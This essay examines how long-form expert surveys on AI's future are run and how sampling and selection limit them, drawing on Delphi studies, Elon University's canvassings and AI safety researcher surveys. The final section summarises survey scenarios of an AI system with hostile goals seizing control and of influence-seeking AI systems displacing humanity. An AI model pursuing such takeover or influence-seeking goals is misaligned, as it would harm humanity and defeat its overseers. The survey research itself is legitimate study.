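# Long-form written surveys of experts on the future of AI: what they show, and how sample size and selection limit them

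## What long-form expert surveys are and what they can be used for

In a long-form expert survey, organisers ask people who know a field to write answers in their own words, ranging from a sentence to a short essay. They might ask, for example, what artificial intelligence (AI) will change about work in the next ten years. Some organisers also ask for numbers, such as a probability or a date, but they mainly want the written answers.

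Researchers who study the future of AI use long-form surveys partly because much of what specialists think is never published. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews with people who work on the dangers of advanced AI, McLean (2024) says that many of these people's ideas exist only in their heads and in lunchtime talk at the laboratories, and gives this as a reason for asking them directly.

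Expert elicitation is the general term for asking specialists for their judgments in a planned way. Morgan, an engineer who has run many elicitations on climate and energy, defines it in the talk *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* as "seeking carefully reasoned judgments from experts about an uncertain quantity or process". Experts often give these judgments as probability distributions, which assign probabilities to the possible values of a quantity such as a temperature or a cost. Some fields use the term only for numerical judgments. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* treats structured elicitation as a quantitative process, while *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* extends it to qualitative matters such as which assumptions a model should make. Long-form surveys are at the qualitative end of this range,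 and usually have far fewer formal procedures than either of these works recommends.

### From the invitation to the published answers

The organisers first choose whom to invite from a list called the sampling frame. This might be the people who published at a conference, the members of a society, or just the organisers' own contacts. Anyone missing from the frame cannot appear in the results, however many people answer. The response rate is the share of those invited who answer, so 50 answers to 1,000 invitations is a rate of 5%. Some organisers count everyone who started the questionnaire and others count only those who finished it, which makes published rates hard to compare.

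Open questions, which respondents answer in free text, are also hard to word. They can be so broad that no two people address the same thing, or so narrow that they give respondents the organisers' view of the problem. Respondents may not accept even a careful definition. McLean defined human-level AI for interviewees as a system that can do roughly all economically valuable cognitive tasks more cheaply than a human. Participants often called the definition a poor one, or said that another question was more interesting and answered that instead. An interviewer notices this as it happens, but someone running a written survey finds out only when the answers are in.

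Essays take effort to write, so many people will tick the boxes and leave the text field empty, which survey researchers call item non-response. If 200 people take part and only 60 write something, a headline figure of 200 respondents is misleading about the essays. A blank is also hard to interpret, because the respondent may have had no view, had no time, or felt unqualified. *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks* reports that experts assessing two flame retardants complained that they could mark "very low confidence" but could not say that a question fell outside their expertise, a difference they considered very important.

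Organisers can then code the written answers, which means sorting them into categories to count or compare them. Coding involves judgment. If a respondent writes that hospitals will buy AI systems before anyone knows who is liable for their mistakes, the answer could go under law, medicine or speed of adoption, and two coders may well choose differently. McLean also warns that a count such as "seven respondents held this view" is a minimum, since others may agree but not have mentioned it. Instead of coding the answers, an editor can choose excerpts to print. This preserves the respondents' reasoning, but the editor's taste determines which views readers see.

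The organisers also choose how much to publish and whether to attach names. If they publish every answer in full, someone else can code the answers again and check the result. Names help readers judge how much a respondent knows about the subject, but respondents who worry about their employer's reaction may write more cautiously if they are named. There is little tested advice on any of these decisions. Even for the more formal elicitations used in health care, *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* reports that the recommendations for almost every choice of method lack empirical evidence.

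### Closed polls, interviews and the Delphi method

In a closed poll, respondents pick from a list or give a number. The numbers are usually summarised by the median, the middle answer when they are ranked from lowest to highest, because a single extreme answer barely moves it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews the large polls of AI researchers. In the 2023 poll, the median date for an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence", roughly machines that outperform humans at every task, was 2047, down from 2060 a year earlier. Polls are good at detecting such shifts because organisers can ask a large group the same question again.

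Polls are much worse at explaining an answer. In the 2023 poll, the median date for "full automation of labor" was 2116, 69 years later than the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to framing, and also point out that full automation requires businesses to adopt the machines as well as inventors to build them. The two dates don't show which of these the surveyed researchers had in mind, but a few hundred written sentences from them might have.

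Interviews produce answers in prose and let researchers ask follow-up questions, but they take a lot of time, so samples are small. McLean held 17 interviews between March 2023 and February 2024. The questions changed gradually as participants commented on them, and not every topic came up in every interview. This is fine for learning how people think, but it makes counts across the interviews unreliable. A written survey with one fixed prompt gives more reliable counts.

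The Delphi method is an older attempt to get some of the benefits of discussion on paper. Experts fill in a questionnaire separately, the organisers send round an anonymous summary of the results, and the experts answer again, usually several times. They are kept apart so that a good speaker or a famous name cannot sway the group. RAND, the American research organisation where the method began, dates it to the late 1940s. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes an experiment with it.

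The best-known early example is Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964). They formed six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons, and asked them for forecasts up to fifty years ahead. They approached about 150 people, of whom 82 (about 55%) answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half of the 82 were RAND staff or consultants. Each panel received four questionnaires, roughly two months apart, and an average of 14.5 people filled in each one.

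For the panel on scientific breakthroughs the first questionnaire was an open question. Gordon and Helmer asked for inventions and discoveries that the respondent thought both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years, and pared the replies down to 49 items. (One was that machines would become the most significant source of intelligence on earth.) From there the exercise turned numerical:

- In the second round the panel members spread their probabilities for each item over a series of periods. Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which each person gave the item an even chance, and took the median and the quartiles, the two values that mark off the earliest and the latest quarter of the answers.
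- In the third they announced reasonable agreement on ten items and sent back 17 of the other 39, some of them reworded, asking anyone who stood well outside the majority to say why.
- In the fourth they put the minority's reasons in front of the whole panel and asked for dates once more.

The panel's median date for wide and socially accepted use of personality-changing drugs was 2050 in the second round, 2000 in the third and 1983 in the fourth. Before answering in the fourth round, the panel had read the dissenters' arguments that research had barely begun and that the public would react badly, but the median still moved earlier. It is unclear whether argument had much to do with these shifts, because Gordon and Helmer had also clarified the wording between rounds and the panel's membership had changed. They only conjectured that the clearer wording had narrowed the spread of answers,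 and were even less sure what had shifted the medians.

A question to the automation panel shows the effect of wording more clearly. Gordon and Helmer replaced a loose phrase about machine intelligence with a machine that "comprehends" standard IQ tests and scores above 150. The panel's median date was 1995, with the middle half of the answers between 1985 and 2025. For the final round, they specified that "comprehends" meant only that the machine could respond to printed questions. The median moved to 1990, and the middle half narrowed to between 1984 and 2000. Much of the earlier disagreement was probably about the meaning of "comprehends" rather than about the future.

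Across all the repeated questions, the spread of answers shrank, typically to about five-eighths of its initial width. Dalkey (1968) reports in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that such rounds normally produce pronounced convergence. But people can converge on a mistake. The same panels' forecast for 1984 included a permanent base on the Moon. RAND later published a harsh review, *Delphi Assessment*, in which Sackman (1974) judged conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and allowed only that it might be useful as an informal exercise for prompting ideas. Gordon and Helmer had regretted not pressing harder for the reasons behind minority opinions. A long-form survey, by contrast, preserves unusual opinions and the reasons for them, but gives the other participants no chance to respond.

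### Three uses for the same answers

People run or read these surveys for one of three purposes, which they do not always state. They may want to measure opinion, such as the share of AI researchers who expect mass unemployment. They may want to forecast whether mass unemployment will happen. Or they may want to collect the reasons for and against expecting it.

Each use requires different respondents. Measuring opinion requires people who resemble the wider group. Forecasting requires people who turn out to be right, so three accurate but atypical experts would be more useful than a perfect cross-section of the profession. The way to find such people is to score their past predictions against events. Collecting considerations requires respondents who differ from one another and explain their views.

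These demands can diverge widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose a university writes to 400 AI researchers and asks what will most delay the use of AI in hospitals. Forty reply. Twenty-four name liability law, fifteen name poor data, and one, who used to work in hospital purchasing, explains that many hospitals have signed ten-year record-system contracts that forbid outside software.

The university can't justify the announcement it now wants to make, that 60% of AI researchers see liability as the main obstacle, because nobody knows what the 360 researchers who didn't reply think. If none of them would have named liability, the true share among the 400 is 6%, and if all of them would have, it is 96%. The real figure is presumably somewhere in between, but it can't be worked out from the forty answers, and people with a grievance about liability may have been the most likely to reply.

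Only one of the 40 respondents made the point about contracts, but that has no bearing on whether it is correct, which someone can check by reading the contracts. If the respondent is right, the survey has found a reason for delay that the other 39 answers did not mention, and this finding would be just as valuable if the response rate had been 2%.

Past studies support this. Gordon and Helmer listed the ideas from their panels that they had not anticipated, including a direct link between the human brain and a computer, and computers that work as "colleagues". In the elicitation on flame retardants, one or a few experts made an ethical case for banning the chemicals before harm was fully proven. *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks* describes the inclusion of such views as an advantage of the method, and adds that expert opinion is often more diverse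 than official consensus documents suggest.

Selection still matters when a researcher is collecting reasons rather than estimating percentages, because it can leave out one side of an argument. Several of McLean's participants criticised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an influential early organisation in AI safety. McLean had approached members of its staff, but none was available, so the interviews contain the criticisms and hardly any of the replies.

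### Morgan's account of expert elicitation

Morgan argues in the talk that most expert elicitation, unlike an opinion poll, does not need a representative sample. Its purpose is to understand the range of responsible judgment in a field, so whoever runs the exercise should include every major school of thought. Morgan's own teams have relied on their reading of the literature to do this. Users of the Delphi method take the same view. *US primary care in 2029*, a Delphi survey on machine learning in family medicine, notes that with a panel of this kind representativeness is "neither intended nor assured".

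Morgan also prefers to print the experts' judgments side by side rather than merge them into one. If two experts work from different models of the science, the average of their answers may describe a view that neither holds.

This argument is a good defence of collecting considerations from a small, deliberately varied group. It doesn't justify claiming that 60% of researchers believe something, because a panel chosen to include every school of thought will overrepresent the small ones. It also doesn't justify sending a survey to a long list of people and publishing whatever comes back. Morgan's experts are picked to cover the field, whereas volunteers are the people who happened to have time to reply, and they may all belong to one camp.

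Morgan would use expert elicitation for forecasting only on topics where someone has predictive expertise, which requires more than knowing a lot, and doubts that such expertise exists where individual and social behaviour decide the outcome. Many questions about AI depend on such behaviour, including whether firms will adopt the technology and whether governments will restrain it. Sarma and colleagues add that AI experts have no track record of predicting human-level AI in particular. Forecasting in prose adds to the difficulty because people use words such as "likely" differently. When members of a US government science advisory board gave the lowest probability they would call "likely", their answers varied by four orders of magnitude. Calling an outcome likely in an essay therefore conveys very little about its probability unless the author adds a figure.

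Morgan's method requires more work from everyone involved than an essay survey does. A junior colleague who has just reviewed the literature usually sits in, and may tell the expert that an answer conflicts with another group's results. Sometimes the expert has forgotten the work and changes the answer. More often the expert knows the work but distrusts that group's instruments, which is also worth recording. Someone answering a written survey alone gets no such prompt. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014), the journal article on which Morgan's talk partly draws, warns against treating elicitation as a cheap alternative to research. Elicitation should build on the best research available, and be used only when that research still leaves too much unknown for a decision that cannot wait.

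## Elon University's essay surveys of technology experts since 2004

Elon University, in North Carolina, has collected written predictions from technology experts for more than twenty years. Its Imagining the Internet Center, founded in 2000, produced 49 reports with the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, from 2004 to 2023. Elon has since run the series alone and renamed its center the Imagining the Digital Future Center ("the Center" below). The Center's leaders are Janna Anderson, a professor of communications at Elon, and Lee Rainie, who directed Pew's internet research for 24 years before moving to Elon.

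The organisers call these exercises canvassings to distinguish them from random-sample surveys. In Pew Research Center's *AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs* (2014), they warn that the results are "not projectable to any population" beyond the people who answered. The recent reports call the canvassings "nonscientific". According to Anderson and Rainie's *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (2026), the Center's mission is to "discover and broadly share a diverse range of opinions and ideas" and so inform public discussion and policy.

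A self-selected group of experts can do a good job of raising considerations, but publicity for the surveys tends to present the results as a measure of expert opinion. *Technology experts worry about the future of being human*, Elon University's news release about the 2025 report, opens with what "a majority of global technology experts" believe, though the results cover only the experts who replied.

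### Who gets an invitation

The oldest names on the invitation list come from Elon's 2003 study of people who had made predictions about the internet between 1990 and 1995. The organisers have added names with each study, including more than 1,000 in the autumn of 2023, more than 1,000 in the last four months of 2024 and about 2,000 in the second half of 2025. Roughly half of those invited to each recent survey were therefore new to the list, so a change in the percentages from one year to the next may reflect only a change in who was asked.

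The list is very broad, including executives, civil servants, campaigners and graduate students, along with academics in law, philosophy, psychology and many other fields. *A New Age of Enlightenment?* (Rainie and Anderson, 2024) reports that 33% of respondents to the 2023 survey who gave a main area of interest were professors or teachers, 17% were research scientists, 14% were futurists or consultants, and only 9% were technology developers or administrators. "Technology experts" here mostly means people who study, teach or comment on technology, so the surveys are a poor guide to what AI engineers think.

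At least ten of the people quoted in the 2014 report on jobs also wrote for the 2025 report, including Vint Cerf, a Google vice president and one of the internet's early engineers. The Center also encourages invitees to share the link, and says this may have had a small "snowball" effect. People tend to forward things to colleagues who share their interests, so this probably increases the number of respondents more than their variety.

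### From the invitation to the printed essay

The three most recent surveys all concern AI, and the Center has published enough about each to follow the numbers down.

| Survey | Invited | Took part | Wrote an answer | Writers as a share of those invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–November 2023 | 2,000 | 328 | 166 | 8.3% |
| December 2024–February 2025 | over 2,000 | 301 | 191 | under 9.6% |
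| December 2025–February 2026 | over 4,000 | 386 | 251 | under 6.3% |

Even these shares are a little too high, because some of the writers may have received the link from a friend rather than from Elon. Elon invited twice as many people to the latest survey but got only 28% more participants.

Between 84% and 90% of the people invited don't reply, so the biggest loss of potential contributors comes at the invitation stage. The Center publishes no comparison between them and the people who replied. Consultants and authors may be more likely to reply than engineers whose employers dislike public comment, because the reports give contributors modest publicity by listing their job titles, companies and sometimes their books.

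The sample shrinks further because many participants don't write an essay. About half left the essay question blank in 2023, and about a third did in the two later surveys. Some participants also skip the closed questions. Elon's news release on the 2024–25 survey says that more than 300 experts answered the questions about human traits. But 301 people took part in total, and the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Being Human in 2035* reports only about 250 to 260 answers to each closed question. Similarly, *Experts have no idea if robots will steal your job* (Frick, 2014), in *Harvard Business Review*, described 2,551 experts as divided over automation. That many had answered at least one of the 2014 survey's eight questions, but only 1,896 had answered the one about jobs.

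For the latest survey, Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Research Methodology, Topline Findings and Acknowledgements* counts anyone who wrote "at least a sentence or two" as having written an answer. It puts the total at 249, while the full report puts it at 251. Just over 200 of these people addressed the question, and a little over 160 wrote in detail. The report relies mainly on the detailed essays, which came from about one in 25 of the people invited.

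The essay question influences what those people write. In the 2024–25 survey, the Center suggested a "500-to-1,000-word piece in op-ed style", though people could write as much as they liked. Op-eds usually argue for one position, so someone who sees considerations on both sides may well write up only the strongest. The Center also asked whether humans' "deepening partnership with and dependence upon AI" would have changed being human for better or worse, wording that presupposes the dependence. The essay question came last, just after closed questions about twelve human traits that AI might damage or improve.

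The latest survey had a similar problem, because respondents answered a set of closed questions on eight "dimensions of resilience" before they wrote. The Center left out those results, saying that the essays did not address the eight dimensions, but it printed the questions because they "might have been on their minds as they wrote". It also asked the essay writers whether they had used a language model. Of the 197 who replied, 74% said they had not, 19% said they had used one somewhat, and 7% said it had made a significant difference, so an argument that appears in more than one essay may have come from the same chatbot.

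For the 2023 survey, the Imagining the Digital Future Center sorted the 166 answers into five themes, such as "Humanity could be greatly enfeebled by AI", and featured several full essays under each. It gave no counts, only phrases such as "a share of these experts" and "a large share", which could mean 20 people or 80. For the latest report, Anderson and Rainie used language models to suggest themes in more than 300 pages of answers, and say that they made all the decisions themselves.

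Few essays are dropped entirely at this stage, and the full 2026 report includes over 200 written responses across more than 370 pages. But far more people will read a summary, which is much more selective. The web summary by Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) lists fifteen "striking assertions" from the essays. They come from twelve people, including the technology consultant Greg Sherwin, who supplied three. One of the assertions is a forecast that people will form "analog communities" with "dumb homes". Choosing assertions because they are striking is a reasonable way to interest readers, but it makes the list a poor guide to what the other essayists wrote.

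Elon posted the complete answers, signed and anonymous, to the 2014 survey and one in 2018, so anyone can recode them. For the 2018 survey, the organisers invited more than 10,000 people and received 979 responses. According to Elon University's *Survey X* (2018), about 63% expected advancing AI to leave most people better off by 2030, and about 37% did not. Yet the summary of themes lists five concerns, from data abuse to "mayhem", followed by three remedies and three benefits. Perhaps respondents who chose the optimistic option still wrote about their worries, or perhaps the editors found the worries more interesting. A reader can check both explanations against the full answers.

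### What the 2025 and 2026 reports found

In the 2024–25 survey, 61% of respondents expected "being human" to change considerably or dramatically by 2035. Half of all respondents expected changes for better and worse in fairly equal measure, 23% expected changes mostly for the worse, and 16% mostly for the better.

The Center also asked about twelve human traits. On nine of them, more respondents expected mainly negative change than mainly positive change. The most negative results were for social and emotional intelligence (50% negative, 14% positive) and trust in shared values and norms (48% negative, 10% positive). Respondents were more hopeful about curiosity, decision-making and creativity. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Experts' views on being human in 2035* (2025) says that "most" of the experts predicted mostly negative change in the nine areas. The highest negative figure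 for any trait was 50%, so "most" is an overstatement even among these respondents.

The essays don't always match the percentages. On curiosity and the capacity to learn, 42% of respondents expected mainly positive change and 29% mainly negative. But the editors write that very few essayists mentioned curiosity as a trait that would grow stronger, and that many worried it would wither. Either the respondents who wrote essays were more worried than those who only answered the multiple-choice questions, or the essayists found the dangers easier to write about. The Center could settle this by publishing the essayists' multiple-choice answers separately. Until it does, the balance of hope and fear in the essays is not a reliable measure of opinion in the whole group.

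The essays are more useful for explaining a divided result. On metacognition, the ability to examine one's own thinking, 36% of respondents expected mainly harm and 27% mainly benefit. The worried essayists argue that people who constantly receive recommendations will stop checking their own reasoning and lose confidence in it. Others think an AI system could show people their own biases. These accounts describe different uses of the technology, and both could be right about different people. A researcher could design an experiment to test them, which would be hard to do from the percentages alone.

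The 2025–26 survey was about resilience, meaning how well people and institutions will cope with AI. In the closed questions, 82% expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life and key systems within ten years, and 56% expected it eventually to influence, guide or control most or nearly all human activity and decisions. 53% expected most people to be somewhat or very resilient, while 45% expected them to be only a little resilient or not at all.

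Anderson and Rainie report as their headline finding that the "vast majority" of respondents want a highly coordinated "resilience infrastructure", built by institutions rather than left to individuals. The Center published no closed-question results on this, so the claim must rest on the editors' reading of the essays. Respondents were also answering an essay prompt about what actions "we" must take right now to reinforce human and systems resilience, so they would mostly propose actions. The finding is best read as a collection of proposals, including independent safety audits, legal limits on some uses of AI, and new rights to contest automated decisions.

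The summary also contains small errors. It gives "20-30 years away" as the time when 13% of respondents expected the larger role for AI, but the option they chose was 10 to 20 years. In the summary, 33% of respondents expect people to be satisfied with AI's influence and 31% expect them to be dissatisfied, while in the detailed results the figures are 31% and 32%. The differences are trivial, but the detailed results are the better source for quotations.

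The essays in the 2026 report make the 53% and 45% much harder to interpret. Marc Rotenberg, who directs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, argues that individuals cannot realistically detect bias or error in complex systems on their own, and that they need courts, regulators, ombudspersons and professional standards to challenge automated decisions. He therefore calls resilience "an institutional property, not just an individual skill". The closed question asked how resilient "most people" would be. Someone who agrees with Rotenberg would find no suitable option, since the answer depends on which institutions exist. Many other essayists expected people simply to accept AI's influence and feel no need to be resilient. It's unclear whether such people would count as very resilient or not resilient at all, and respondents may have decided this differently.

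Paul Saffo, a Silicon Valley forecaster, expects AI to eliminate solitude, a topic the closed questions did not cover. He thinks people will find the new systems so tempting to talk to that they will choose never to be alone, "just as we choose to not sit in the dark" now that there is electric light. This is one person's speculation, and the comparison with lighting does not make it more likely. But Saffo proposes a mechanism, and researchers can measure how much time people spend entirely alone.

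### How the experts compare with the public

The Center has also put some of its questions to representative samples of US adults. The closest match is a July 2025 poll that asked 1,005 adults about the same twelve traits (Imagining the Digital Future Center, *Methodology and topline findings*, 2025). A polling firm drew the sample at random from its own panel, which it had recruited mostly from random addresses, and the margin of error is plus or minus 3.5 percentage points. No margin of error can be calculated for the experts. The table gives the percentage of each group who expected more negative than positive change by 2035, and the percentage who expected the reverse.

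| Trait | Experts: negative | Experts: positive | Public: negative | Public: positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep thinking about complex ideas | 50 | 21 | 53 | 14 |
| Social and emotional intelligence | 50 | 14 | 55 | 9 |
| Confidence in own abilities | 48 | 16 | 43 | 17 |
| Trust in shared values and norms | 48 | 10 | 41 | 9 |
| Mental well-being | 45 | 14 | 42 | 12 |
| Empathy and moral judgment | 45 | 12 | 49 | 8 |
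| Individual agency | 44 | 29 | 49 | 11 |
| Identity, meaning and purpose | 39 | 18 | 42 | 9 |
| Metacognition | 36 | 27 | 53 | 10 |
| Decision-making | 30 | 40 | 48 | 16 |
| Creativity | 30 | 39 | 45 | 17 |
| Curiosity and capacity to learn | 29 | 42 | 38 | 24 |

The public was more negative than positive about all twelve traits. Experts and the public gave similar answers on social and emotional traits but differed widely on thinking skills, where many experts see AI as a help. Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) lists individual agency, the ability to act independently, among the areas of similar concern. The two groups' negative answers on agency were similar, but experts were almost three times as likely as the public to expect mainly positive change.

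The Center cautions that AI and the news about it moved quickly in the six months between the two surveys. For the general question about the essence of being human, it asked experts about "AI and related technologies" but the public about "LLMs" (large language models such as the one behind ChatGPT), although it says the questions were identical. The public was also much more likely to answer "I don't know", at 20% against 5% of experts on that question.

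The experts were more optimistic than the public about some effects of AI and more pessimistic about others. In 2023, Rainie and Anderson asked the experts and 1,021 US adults several of the same questions about life in 2040. Among the experts, 72% expected AI to have a mainly positive effect on day-to-day work tasks, compared with 31% of the public. But 79% of experts expected a mainly negative effect on privacy, compared with 66% of the public. Part of both gaps arises because the public could choose "not sure" and the experts could not.

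The 2023 experts also answered questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches humans at almost all cognitive tasks, and were almost evenly divided. Some 45% thought a scientific consensus by 2040 that AGI had been achieved was likely, and 49% thought it unlikely. On a separate question, 48% thought it likely that AGI "could pose" an existential risk to humanity at some point, meaning a risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent loss, and 46% thought it unlikely. The "could pose" wording is ambiguous, because someone who puts the risk at 2% could agree with it.

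The 2026 report can be compared only loosely with public opinion. The Center polled 1,505 US adults in May 2026, and Rainie and Anderson (2026) reported in *Human Purpose in Peril* that 63% said AI already heavily influenced their daily routine or would do so within five years, whereas the experts' 82% referred to society as a whole over ten years. Of the adults polled, 55% were not confident that people would keep their ability to think critically, which roughly matches the experts' doubts about resilience.

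Yet when the Center asked people who use language models about themselves, 42% said the tools had improved their critical thinking and 8% said they had worsened it. For creativity, the figures were 45% and 8%. People are poor judges of their own thinking, so these answers hardly refute the pessimists. They do mean that both groups largely fear effects on other people or effects that are still to come.

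### The 2014 predictions for 2025

Most predictions in the recent reports are for 2035 or 2040. The 2014 report on jobs asked about 2025, so its predictions can be checked sooner. Between November 2013 and January 2014, Pew and Elon invited more than 12,000 people, using their own list, several academic and activist mailing lists, and that of Pew's internet project. They asked whether AI and robots would displace more jobs than they created by 2025. Of the 1,896 who answered, 48% said yes and 52% said no.

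The near-even split gave little guidance to anyone planning for 2025, and it is still unclear which side was right, because no official statistic counts the jobs that AI has created or displaced. An anonymous computer scientist from Princeton University predicted this difficulty in 2014, writing that the new jobs would be diffuse and that robots' part in creating them would be hard to trace. The most alarming predictions, of mass unemployment and social breakdown by 2025, did not come true. US unemployment stayed below 5% throughout that year, which is compatible with AI having caused either a small net loss or a small net gain of jobs.

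Some respondents on opposite sides of the split gave similar written answers. Jeremy Epstein, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, was among the 48% but expected the net number of jobs lost to be "fairly small". Bob Briscoe of British Telecom, also among the 48%, expected unemployment to stay at similar levels. Brian Butler of the University of Maryland, on the other side, doubted that AI would cause large shifts in employment but expected lower wages and less skilled work in many areas. These three views are closer to one another than to those of many people who gave the same answer. For other respondents, the answer depended on what "displaced" meant. Oscar Gandy, a retired communications professor, would answer yes if it included replacement by worse-paid jobs. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, would answer yes if it meant getting rid of dull work, which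 he considered a good thing. The journalist John Markoff objected that the form did not offer the right answer, "too hard to predict".

Self-driving cars provide a better test, because many respondents made specific claims about them. Stowe Boyd, a technology analyst, wrote that their widespread use would be "the immediate end of taxi drivers and truck drivers" and described a 2025 in which most people's labour was no longer needed. An anonymous business school professor said that automated cars would not come into use. Both were wrong. By 2025 Waymo, a sister company of Google, was carrying paying passengers in driverless cars in several American cities, but people still drove nearly all of the country's taxis and trucks.

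Doc Searls, then at Harvard's Berkman Center, came much closer. He thought 2025 was too early for large numbers of self-driving cars, "except perhaps in a few isolated geographies", because regulators at every level of government would have to adapt rules written for human drivers. William Schrader, who co-founded an early internet provider, also expected the delay to be social rather than technical, and thought fear of job losses would be a major cause. He predicted that society would not allow freely roaming driverless vehicles by 2025, but some cities had allowed them by then.

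The cautious respondents did worse on language and everyday AI. Christopher Wilkinson, a retired European Union official, expected the vast majority of people to be "untouched by these technologies for the foreseeable future". By May 2026, 65% of US adults had used a language model in the past week, according to Rainie and Anderson's poll. John Lazzaro, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued more carefully, accepting that there might soon be enough computing power to imitate the brain's pattern recognition but doubting that anyone would have the ideas needed to use it by 2025. Lazzaro reasoned that fundamental ideas take a research community decades to work out, so the signs would already be visible. Three years after Lazzaro's response, researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. By contrast, Cerf and Varian both expected people to be holding conversations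 with computers by 2025, and Cerf thought that Google's search would become a dialogue.

With 1,896 answers to choose from, it would be surprising if none had turned out as well as those from Searls and Cerf. A reader in 2014 could not have known from the report to trust Searls on cars and distrust Lazzaro on algorithms, since both reasoned clearly and knew their subjects. A fair test of the group would be to score a random sample of the published answers, including the vague ones.

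The optimists and pessimists among the respondents did agree that "soft skills" would protect human workers, as Rainie recalled in a talk described in Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Public fears about the impact of AI systems on the essence* (2025). These skills were empathy, judgment and other social abilities that computers lacked. The two halves of the group agreed on this more than on anything else, so it was the prediction that the fewest of them had reason to question. Rainie now thinks the gap between people and computers has narrowed, because computers increasingly mimic emotional, social and moral intelligence. The 2026 poll is consistent with this. Among Americans who use language models, 43% use them for major decisions, and 24% use them to rehearse difficult encounters with other people. This doesn't show that AI has replaced counsellors or nurses, and soft skills may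 yet protect many jobs.

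## Written answers from AI safety researchers and the reviews of Carlsmith's report

Elon's invitation list covers almost anyone with a professional interest in technology. Between 2020 and 2023, other organisers put written questions to a much narrower group of people who worked professionally on the dangers of advanced AI. Their response rates were much higher, at 56% and 38% in the two surveys below, and many had thought about the subject for years. But most had presumably chosen the work because they took the danger seriously, so their answers don't represent those of AI researchers in general. Most of the answers also predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and are best read as a record of how specialists reasoned at the time.

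### Two surveys of the same community

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, describe a survey that they sent in August 2020 to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, of whom 75 answered. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to say how likely it was that each of these scenarios had been responsible:

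- "Superintelligence": a single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of taking over the world.
- Influence-seeking: developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence, and humanity dies out or permanently loses control when these systems fail.
- Easy-to-measure goals: AI systems pursue targets that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence over the future.
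- War: developments in AI make a war between humans possible or much worse.
- Misuse: someone deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe.

A sixth option was "other scenarios". The median answers for the five named scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, but most respondents had strong views about which scenarios were likely, and those views differed. 64% of respondents gave at least three scenarios a probability of 10% or less, and every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. Respondents had low confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (random guessing) to 6 (certainty).

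"Other scenarios" had the highest median, at 20%. Some respondents described the scenarios they had in mind, most of which had never been written up publicly, according to Clarke and colleagues. These descriptions were probably the most valuable part of the survey for anyone collecting considerations, but the published summary leaves them out. At least a few were variations on the first three scenarios, so the 20% overstates how much probability respondents gave to new ones.

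The organisers later acknowledged several faults in their categories. The scenarios overlapped, so respondents could not always tell where a catastrophe belonged. The name "Superintelligence" was a mistake, because the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book of that title describes many scenarios. The definition of a catastrophe "due to AI" included any catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by handling AI differently. A reader pointed out that this would include a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-designed AI system would have prevented if anyone had built one. The organisers had meant to include such cases but hadn't said so clearly, and one respondent remembered being unsure how to treat them.

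Respondents also estimated the overall probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI. Alexander (2021), in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, reports from the unpublished full paper that the median was about 10% and that answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%. People who worked on policy were slightly more worried about war and misuse, while people who worked on technology were slightly more worried about technical failures. Alexander puts the difference at something like 10% versus 15%. People may come to see the danger they study as more likely, or they may have chosen to study it because they already thought it was.

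In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people, including MIRI's research team, people who had recently left OpenAI, and researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind, the funder Open Philanthropy and two university institutes. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been, first because humanity had done too little technical safety research, and second because AI systems had not done what the people deploying them intended. Forty-four people answered. The median answers were 20% for the first question and 30% for the second, and the means were about 30% and 40%.

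Respondents could add comments, and those who did had given answers to the first question ranging from 1.9% to 98%. Many of the comments are about what the questions meant:

- One respondent gave 50% to the second question, but would have given about 15% on a narrower reading that excluded futures in which nobody ever builds sufficiently advanced AI.
- Another gave 15% to the first question and 30% to the second. The 15% assumed that safety researchers would hand over a blueprint that the builders of AI might ignore. If the researchers built the system themselves, the two answers would be about the same.
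- A third was unsure whether a wonderful future that could have been far better still would count as "drastically less", and tried to split the difference.

The first of these people gave answers that differed by more than a factor of three depending on how they read the question. A reader could not have learned this from the numbers alone. But the comments are also biased. Bensinger noticed that people who gave high probabilities were much more likely to write substantive comments, so anyone who reads the comments for arguments will find more from the worried respondents.

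A few people also had a large effect on the averages. Five of the 27 respondents who named an employer worked at MIRI, and their mean answer to the second question was 80%. The mean for the other 22 was 28%, so including the five raises the mean to about 37%.

Bensinger's survey drew on many of the same organisations as Clarke and colleagues' survey nine months earlier. The median was 30% for Bensinger's second question but 10% for Clarke and colleagues' overall risk, even though their question also included war and misuse. The share of respondents from MIRI probably explains some of the difference, since only one of the 43 people who named an employer in the earlier survey worked there. The format may also have mattered. Clarke and colleagues offered a list of probabilities with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which could have made low answers look normal, while Bensinger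 left a blank to fill in. Some of Bensinger's respondents also knew that Bensinger thought the risk was high.

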